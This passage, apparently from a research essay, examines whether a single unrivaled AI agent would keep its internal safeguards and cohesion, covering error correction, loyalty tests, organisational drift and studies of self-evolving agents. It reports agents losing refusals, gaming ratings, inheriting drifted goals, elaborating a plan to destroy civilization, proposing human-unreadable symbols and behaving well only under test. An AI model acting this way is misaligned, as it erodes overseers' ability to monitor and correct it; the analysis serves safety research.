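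Another commenter doubts that competition keeps existing governments stable, and thinks the United States would be much the same if no other country could compete with it. The opening speaker answers that the states would then have less reason to remain in the union and more reason to grab a larger share for themselves. Neither offers evidence, and the comparison with AI is loose, since the components of an agent need not have interests or resources of their own. But where components can gain by cheating, the threat of cheats keeps policing useful, just as the threat of cancer keeps an animal's defences against it useful.

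Foresight is the most important alternative to selection. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable AI system would usually try to protect its goals from change. Such a system judges a proposed change by its current goals. If the change would lead its future self to pursue something else, those goals would be less fully achieved, so the system has a reason to prevent it. Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he called this tendency goal-content integrity and expected it of agents with almost any final goal.

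Both arguments extend easily to cohesion, though neither is mainly about it. An agent's parts waste resources when they work against each other and divert resources when they pursue goals of their own. An agent that foresees this has a reason to maintain its policing even if no rival would exploit the weakness. Foresight requires only one agent, whereas selection requires many, some of which fail, before the better mechanism becomes common. However, a lone agent may not get a second attempt if it is wrong.

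Omohundro and Bostrom assume an agent with a settled set of goals by which it can judge a change. In a collective, the cohesion mechanisms produce something like a single set of goals. While these mechanisms work, the agent has a reason to preserve them. Once some of its parts have different goals, those parts have a reason to oppose repairing the mechanisms, and we can no longer infer from the argument which side will prevail. Foresight is therefore more useful for preventing decay than for reversing it.

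The other difficulty is that both writers allow an exception. An agent may gain by deleting part of its goals if that part takes a lot of resources to store and is very unlikely to affect any future decision. Omohundro considered this very risky, because circumstances could change and make the deleted part important again. An agent could reason the same way about an idle policing mechanism, and run the same risk.

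### Copying without errors

The premise that the mechanisms vary would be false if they stayed the same in every copy. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence would make such permanence technically feasible. They say it could perfectly preserve detailed specifications of many different values, and that institutions built on it could, with high probability, pursue those values competently for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Digital error correction is central to their argument.

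The majority repair described earlier also works on single bits. Suppose each bit in a file of 10¹³ bits, a little over a terabyte, has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. A single copy would then collect about 10 million errors per interval. With three copies, a majority vote on each bit leaves about 10¹³ × 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 30 errors. With five copies, at least three must flip, and the expected number of errors falls to 10¹³ × 10 × (10⁻⁶)³ = 0.0001.

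| Copies | Expected errors left after each check | Average time to an error, with daily checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | less than a day |
| 3 | 30 | less than a day |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 27 years |
| 7 | 0.00000000035 | 8 million years |
| 9 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 trillion years |

Each extra pair of copies lengthens the wait enormously, so in this respect a long life requires only a few extra copies. This holds only if the copies fail independently, which is a reason to store them far apart and run them on different systems.

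Random copying errors are the closest software equivalent of the mutations that blinded cavefish. An agent can reduce them to almost nothing with modest precautions, so they would not accumulate the way mutations do in organisms. Assadi adds that such systems need not age or die, could respond intelligently to threats to their hardware, and could return to an earlier state if their goals had changed.

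Researchers sympathetic to lock-in have been cautious about how strong a conclusion to draw. Holden Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could produce societies that remain stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed this among the weakest parts of his case, because he had treated it loosely and relied only on informal notes by Riedel. Later work by Finnveden and colleagues is much more thorough, but it makes exceptions for worldwide catastrophes and for intelligent action, and an agent redesigning itself is an example of intelligent action.

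### Changes that error correction preserves

Majority repair restores whatever most of the copies contain. If a faulty update reaches three copies out of five, the next check overwrites the two good ones. If the agent deliberately installs the update on all five, the copies match, so there is nothing to repair, and error correction then protects the fault as reliably as it protected the original.

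The risk from updates therefore depends on how many there are and how well the agent tests them, not on the number of copies. Suppose each update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging the policing mechanism without anyone noticing. With one update a week, the chance of at least one such fault within 20 years is about 65 per cent. If better testing catches 99 of every 100 of these faults, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Over 2,000 years, however, it rises to about 65 per cent even with the better testing.

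Learning raises the same problem. Training a neural network on one task adjusts the same numbers that produce the rest of its behaviour, so it can also change how the network behaves on other tasks, a software counterpart of pleiotropy. This makes an agent's goals and rules of cooperation harder to protect than if they were stored separately from everything it learns. Researchers have begun to measure losses of earlier behaviour in language models that update themselves.

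Copies that start out identical can also diverge because they have different experiences. Shulman proposes replacing each copy after a short period with a fresh one from the same saved state, which he says would prevent "ideological drift". The saved state could first undergo exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of its software. Copies could then staff an army, a bureaucracy or a police force, all with the same motives.

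This works well for jobs that a copy can finish before it is replaced. For longer jobs, the copy needs to keep what it has learned, so Shulman proposes saving a new state after the learning. Later copies then also inherit anything else that changed in the meantime. He also describes experiments in which thousands or millions of copies receive different training. The most productive become the template for the next generation, and the rest face deletion. Those copies meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, although the superorganism chooses which ones reproduce.

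Selection for productivity inside the agent would not maintain cohesion unless the tests also measured cohesion. Shulman's loyalty tests could maintain it if every new template had to pass them. The outcome also depends on whether the agent compares each template with its predecessor or with the original. If each template may differ from its predecessor by up to 0.1 per cent on some measure of loyalty, a thousand small changes in the same direction could add up to a complete reversal. Applying the same limit to differences from the original would keep the total change within 0.1 per cent. This stricter rule is safer, but it would also reject improvements that took the policing far from the original, and the agent might need those to deal with a new kind of cheat.

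The testing and repair system can be maintained without an endless series of checkers, because the repair program can be among the files it repairs and several copies can inspect one another. Shulman describes joint teams for enforcing treaties between powers that distrust each other. Copies from each side monitor together, regularly return to their saved states, and can raise the alarm independently. A similar team inside one agent would make it less likely that a single flaw disabled every inspector. But the members of Shulman's teams watch one another closely because they serve different powers. An agent that had removed all such divisions would have to supply that vigilance in some other way and keep spending resources on it.

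### Saving on safeguards that seem idle

An agent can lose a working safeguard without any copying error or cheat if it decides that the safeguard isn't worth maintaining. In one sense this resembles selection against a costly trait, but it doesn't require competing variants or successive generations, and a single decision can remove the safeguard from every copy on the same day.

Whether a foresighted agent would make that decision depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a safeguard uses 1 per cent of the agent's output each year, and that without it there is a chance h per year of a breakup that ends everything the agent hopes to achieve. If that future is worth V years of output, the safeguard is worth keeping as long as

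h × V > 0.01

An agent that expects to gain a million years' worth of output should keep the safeguard even if the yearly chance of a breakup is only slightly above one in 100 million. Having no rivals probably increases V, because nobody else is likely to cut the agent's future short, so a patient agent has more reason to protect its cohesion after its victory than before. But a component that is responsible only for the next ten years' output would drop the safeguard unless the yearly chance were above one in a thousand. Even a very patient agent could therefore lose its safeguards if it left such decisions to less patient components.

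The agent also has to estimate h, and it can learn little from the years when the safeguard worked about what would happen without one. A long record without trouble may mean that the danger has gone or that the safeguard is effective.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described how organisations get this wrong. He pictured work as movement within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. People constantly make small changes to how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas. But people also discover which ways take less effort, and managers push for lower costs, so the work drifts away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. If the organisation can't recover after crossing the third boundary, an accident may follow.

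One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes added equipment, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, a transfer to a route with a different berth, and pressure to save time. People in different departments had made these decisions, each trying to be cost-effective, and none could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen thought that if an extra precaution had blocked the immediate cause of such an accident, another cause would probably have triggered it at another time.

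Having several layers of defence makes the problem worse in one respect, because losing one layer has no visible effect. Suppose an agent has four independent safeguards, each of which misses one cheat in 100, and 1,000 cheats arise every year. A cheat gets past all four about once in 100,000 years. If a component switches off one safeguard to save resources, the interval falls to 1,000 years, but there is still a 99 per cent chance that no cheat gets through in the next decade, so the change appears to have done no harm. If another component then switches off a second safeguard, a cheat gets through about once in ten years. With only one left, about ten get through every year.

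Part of Rasmussen's account does not apply to an agent without rivals. He blamed the drift on pressure for cost-effectiveness in an "aggressive, competitive environment", and an unrivaled agent faces no such competition. But the tendency to find easier ways of working doesn't depend on the market, and it could arise in an AI agent that rewards its components for finishing tasks with less computation. An agent with an open-ended goal will also always have another use for the resources that policing takes. So the pressure would probably be weaker than in a shipping company, but it might last much longer.

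The evidence for the model comes mainly from accident investigations, which leave out organisations that cut costs for decades and came to no harm. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports that simulations of a variety of scenarios reproduce the drift Rasmussen described. These results make it more credible that his assumptions lead to drift, but they don't show how common drift is or whether an AI agent would satisfy the assumptions.

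Rasmussen also considered how to stop the drift. Widening the safety margin tends to fail, because people adapt to the new margin and use it up. Safety campaigns counter the drift only while they continue. He thought the most promising approach was to make the boundary visible to the people near it and let them practise coping there.

An unrivaled agent could similarly release harmless test cheats among its own components and record which safeguards catch them. With 100 tests a year, a safeguard that catches 99 per cent of cheats would miss about one. If its catch rate fell to 90 per cent, it would miss about ten, and the agent would notice within a year, probably long before a real cheat got past all the other layers. The tests would also keep an otherwise idle safeguard in use and give the agent a reason not to switch it off. They would have to be unannounced and hard to recognise, because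 components that could recognise a test might behave well only during tests. They would not show whether the safeguards could catch kinds of cheating that the agent had not thought to imitate.

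## What self-updating AI systems show so far

Researchers can't observe an unrivaled agent over thousands of updates, but they have measured a smaller version of the problem. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and avoid false claims. If a model later updates itself to get better at coding, for example, the updates may no longer reward those restraints. The restraints are then under something like relaxed selection, with successive versions of the model in place of generations.

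The comparison is loose, because a refusal protects people outside the system, while a cohesion mechanism protects the system from its own parts. A loss of refusals therefore shows only that self-updating can wear away behaviour it doesn't reward. It also matters whether the system retrains the model, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or leaves the weights alone and adds notes from past tasks to the model's instructions for later tasks.

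### The claim that three properties conflict

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a society of AI agents that keeps improving itself in complete isolation from outside correction cannot stay as safe as it was at the start. An agent with neither rivals nor human supervisors would be isolated in this sense, so the claim would apply to it if it kept updating itself.

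Their model treats each agent as a probability distribution over possible texts. In each round the agents together produce a sample of N texts, which they may filter by rules of their own. Every agent then retrains to make the texts in that sample as likely as possible. A separate distribution, here called H, represents human standards and gives nearly all its probability to safe texts. The distance between H and the agents' distribution P is

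D = Σ H(z) log [H(z) / P(z)]

where the sum runs over all texts z. D is zero if the two distributions match, and it is large if the agents rarely produce texts that the human standard favours. Isolation means that the agents' next state depends only on their current one, with no new information about H.

The argument has two parts. The first uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing a message cannot add information about its source. So agents that retrain only on their own output can't learn more about human standards than they knew at the start.

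The second part concerns behaviour that is missing from the sample. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of the agents' texts, a sample of N texts has a (1 − p)ᴺ chance of containing no example of it. For a behaviour found in one text in 10,000 and a sample of 10,000 texts, that chance is about 37 per cent. A missing behaviour gets no "maintenance signal", because retraining has no example to keep up its probability. Wang and colleagues assume that its probability then shrinks. If the behaviour was safe, the lost probability goes either to unsafe texts or to a narrower range of safe ones, and they argue that D increases in both cases.

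### What the proof leaves open

The data processing inequality can't show that safety declines. It forbids a gain in information but doesn't require a loss, and an agent that changes its weights in a reversible way keeps all the information it had. Having information about a standard also doesn't imply complying with it, since an agent that always did the opposite of what the standard required would carry as much information about it as one that always complied.

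The predicted decline comes from the added assumption about missing behaviour. It states that if a round's sample contains neither the behaviour nor anything similar, the behaviour's expected probability in the next round is at most

(1 − η)P + r

P is the behaviour's current probability, η is a fraction between 0 and 1, and r is a further allowance. The paper doesn't derive this bound or estimate η and r, although the prediction depends on them. Under the bound, the probability can level off at r/η. If η is 0.1 and r is 0.00001, that level is one in 10,000, so a behaviour already this rare would not have to decline.

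The assumption also covers only the rounds in which the behaviour is missing. Suppose that an agent reproduces the frequencies in its sample, like the urns in the earlier illustration of drift. A behaviour with a frequency of one in 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of disappearing in the first round, but averages about 1.6 in 10,000 if it survives, so its expected frequency doesn't change. However, it can't return once it is missing from a sample, and drift would eliminate it within 20 rounds about 91 per cent of the time. A behaviour found in half of all texts would typically shift by only about two percentage points over the same period. The argument is therefore plausible for rare behaviours, such as the right response to an unusual danger, and much weaker for common ones.

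In real language models, training on one kind of refusal can also strengthen others, so a behaviour may survive many rounds without appearing in a sample.

An isolated agent could also maintain its safety training by keeping examples from it and retraining on them in every round. It would learn nothing new about human standards, but the examples would keep supplying the signal that is missing under the theorem's assumptions. The theorem doesn't cover such an agent because it assumes that all training data come from what the agents currently produce. This is a serious omission for an unrivaled agent, which could protect the stored examples with error correction.

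Wang and colleagues also compare safety to a low-entropy state, which the second law of thermodynamics suggests will decay without outside energy. This comparison adds little to the case for decay, because their own argument predicts that the agents' output will concentrate on fewer kinds of text, which lowers the output's entropy.

### Twenty rounds with a small model

Wang and colleagues tested the prediction with two systems built from Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and ran each for 20 rounds. One system used reinforcement learning, training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. One agent set questions, another learned by answering them, and the results updated the question-setter. In the other system, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a memory.

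After each round, the researchers tested the agents' resistance to attack on 50 harmful requests and their truthfulness on 817 questions. Under reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm), and the agents became less truthful. With memory, the success rate of attacks rose more slowly, but truthfulness fell faster. The researchers suggest that the summaries passed on and reinforced mistakes.

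These results agree with the prediction but hardly test the theorem. In the theorem, agents retrain to imitate their own samples, whereas the first system uses reinforcement learning, which follows rewards, and the second relies on stored summaries. The paper reports no comparison system that received outside correction, so the experiment can't show that isolation caused the decline. Both systems also used the same small model, which scored 3.6 out of 5 for harmfulness under attack at the start.

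The decline under reinforcement learning probably came from selection for success at the question game, though random loss could have contributed. The reported scores are averages of individual agents' behavior, so they don't show whether the agents still worked together or controlled one another.

### What happened on Moltbook

The paper takes its title from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where Wang and colleagues looked for examples of decay. One agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined it and wrote doctrine. When another agent posted a plan for destroying human civilization, later participants added details instead of objecting. One agent answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeating an irrelevant compliment.

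The agents in these examples failed to police one another but did not turn against each other. If anything, they agreed too readily. A collective could apparently stay united even after losing the restraints people wanted it to have.

Another group of agents discussed replacing English with a system of 256 logical symbols that would take less computation. This is the only clear example in these studies of a less demanding substitute for a costly trait, in this case language that people can read. The paper doesn't measure how much computation the agents saved or how widely they adopted the symbols.

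The examples are weak evidence that safety decays in isolation. The paper doesn't count how often such posts appeared or show that they became more common. It also doesn't show that any model was retrained on the posts, which the theorem requires. Some of the posts, such as scripture for a lobster religion, may only be role-play.

It is also unclear how isolated Moltbook was. Wang and colleagues call it a closed system, but they do not report checking which posts people wrote or told their agents to write. They also attribute the call to overthrow humanity to a "user". If people prompted the most striking posts, those posts reveal little about what agents do when left alone.

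### Refusals lost while improving at other tasks

Better evidence comes from experiments that measured the same system before and after it updated itself. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined several such systems in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In one, Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. All the tested versions became less safe. The researchers note that safety can decline even when the self-made training data contain nothing openly harmful. They tested two models every ten steps over 200 steps of training and found that safety declined gradually. An agent that practised using a computer lost its habit of avoiding phishing sites.

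Absolute-Zero rewards correct solutions, so refusals may have declined as a side effect of changes that improved coding (pleiotropy). But random changes could also have eroded refusals, since nothing rewarded them. Researchers can separate these causes in digital organisms. A comparable test for Absolute-Zero might alter the model's weights by the same amount as training did, without rewarding any particular skill.

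Memory can weaken restraints much faster. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent three rounds of practice on ordinary software problems and let it store the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of harmful coding requests before the practice, but only 54.4 per cent when it had its notes. The model's weights had not changed, so deleting the notes would restore the original behaviour. The change is therefore closer to plastic loss, as in the Yellowstone moose, than to evolution.

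A single event can also trigger the loss of safe behaviour. In a customer service simulation, an agent remained as safe as before for more than 50 rounds, then abruptly became unsafe after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. Here the cause was selection for high ratings rather than relaxed selection, since the agent's memory favoured whatever customers had rewarded.

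Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that notes from harmless tasks made seven models less safe. In one web-browsing test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 37 to 51 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer instructions might have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced the notes with other text of the same length. The shares fell to 38 and 17 per cent, so the content of the notes was responsible.

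The notes described how to complete tasks but rarely when to stop, and giving a model more of them made it less safe. Here too, selection was for something other than safety. However, some of the increase in unsafe behaviour came from greater competence rather than weaker restraint. Sometimes the notes only helped a model format its actions correctly, so it completed a harmful task that it had previously failed. This was the main cause in 39 per cent of the cases the researchers inspected for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated household, but only 9 per cent on the web.

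Shao and colleagues describe a system that searched for the best way to organise its coding work and settled on producing three answers and combining them in a final step. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The final step tended to choose the most detailed answer, even when that answer was also the most harmful. But these figures measure the whole system's output, and none of its parts gained at the others' expense.

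### Goals that drift and pass to a successor

Other researchers study goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, then sent it news and staff messages that favoured the opposite goal. All four drifted to some extent. They drifted much less when explicitly told to ignore the other goal, and the best model then kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the pieces of words that such models process).

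A year later, in *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted it across the experiments. In a related test, some models recognised the right goal and bought the right shares, but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

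These experiments are mainly relevant to the premise that later copies inherit faults. The newer models took on the drift just by reading a record of what their predecessor had done, so an unrivaled agent that regularly replaced its components with fresh copies would also have to check the records it passed on to them. The experiments don't show relaxed selection, because the messages actively pushed the agents towards another goal. They also didn't retrain any model, and each measured the conduct of one agent at a time.

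It is unclear how readily drift is passed on in this way. The takeover test used the record of only one drifting run, and preliminary results from a simulated emergency room suggest that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

### Which remedies worked

Wang and colleagues propose several ways to stop the decay, including outside checks on training data, periodic returns to a safe earlier version, and fresh data from the real world, but they didn't test any of these. The other studies tested a few related remedies, and the table gives the results that include a baseline from before the system changed.

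| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Before changes | After changes | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a coding agent to use its notes only as a reference (Shao and colleagues) | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| The same instruction in service, sales, medical and financial cases (Shao and colleagues) | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| A safety instruction for the step that combines answers (Shao and colleagues) | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

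These instructions undid between a fifth and two-fifths of the damage. Retraining did little better. A short course of safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

Zhao and colleagues tested a method similar to replaying old training data. They added harmful tasks to the agents' experience and stored examples of the agents refusing them. These examples largely prevented the rise in successful harmful requests, even when the memory also contained examples of agents carrying out harmful tasks. But the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often.

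In *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an outside check on each update was far more effective. *DoppelVet* used small programs that move through a grid and earn a score for reaching a goal. The basic system judged an update only by the score and the number of steps. In one grid, the program had to avoid disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Four updates earned the same score in the same number of steps, but two received a safety score of 50 and the other two 0.

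The basic system couldn't distinguish between these updates, so its choice among them was neutral with respect to safety. Of the six studies, this one is therefore the closest to random loss. The researchers followed 464 starting programs through ten updates each. About 30 per cent became less safe at some point, but only 8 per cent were still less safe at the end. Programs often regained safety through the same blind process that had removed it, probably because there were so few possible programs.

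DoppelVet checks an update before the system keeps it. It searches for an alternative with the same score and number of steps but visibly different behaviour, runs both from the same starting point, and uses a language model to judge whether the proposed update is riskier. With this check, only two of the 464 programs became less safe at some point, and neither was less safe at the end. The system still kept about 90 per cent of the safe updates it could have accepted.

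The check helped much less in a more realistic test. When Duan and colleagues used it to choose memories for customer-service agents, the agents broke the rules in 34 of 176 conversations, compared with 40 under the basic system. The near-perfect result on the grids may depend on how simple they are.

The language model that judged the updates also stayed the same throughout. An isolated agent could keep such a judge, but it would have to stop its own updates from altering the judge. Returning to an earlier version might provide a second safeguard, but Duan and colleagues switched that feature off during the ten updates, and none of the other five studies tested it.

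None of the six studies compares AI systems that face rival groups with systems that don't, and none measures how well the members of a group keep one another from cheating, so they can't show whether the loss of rivals weakens cohesion. To find out, researchers could let groups of agents compete for many rounds and copy the more successful groups. They could then give every group exactly one successor, as Wade did with his control beetles, and measure whether members become worse at keeping one another from cheating.
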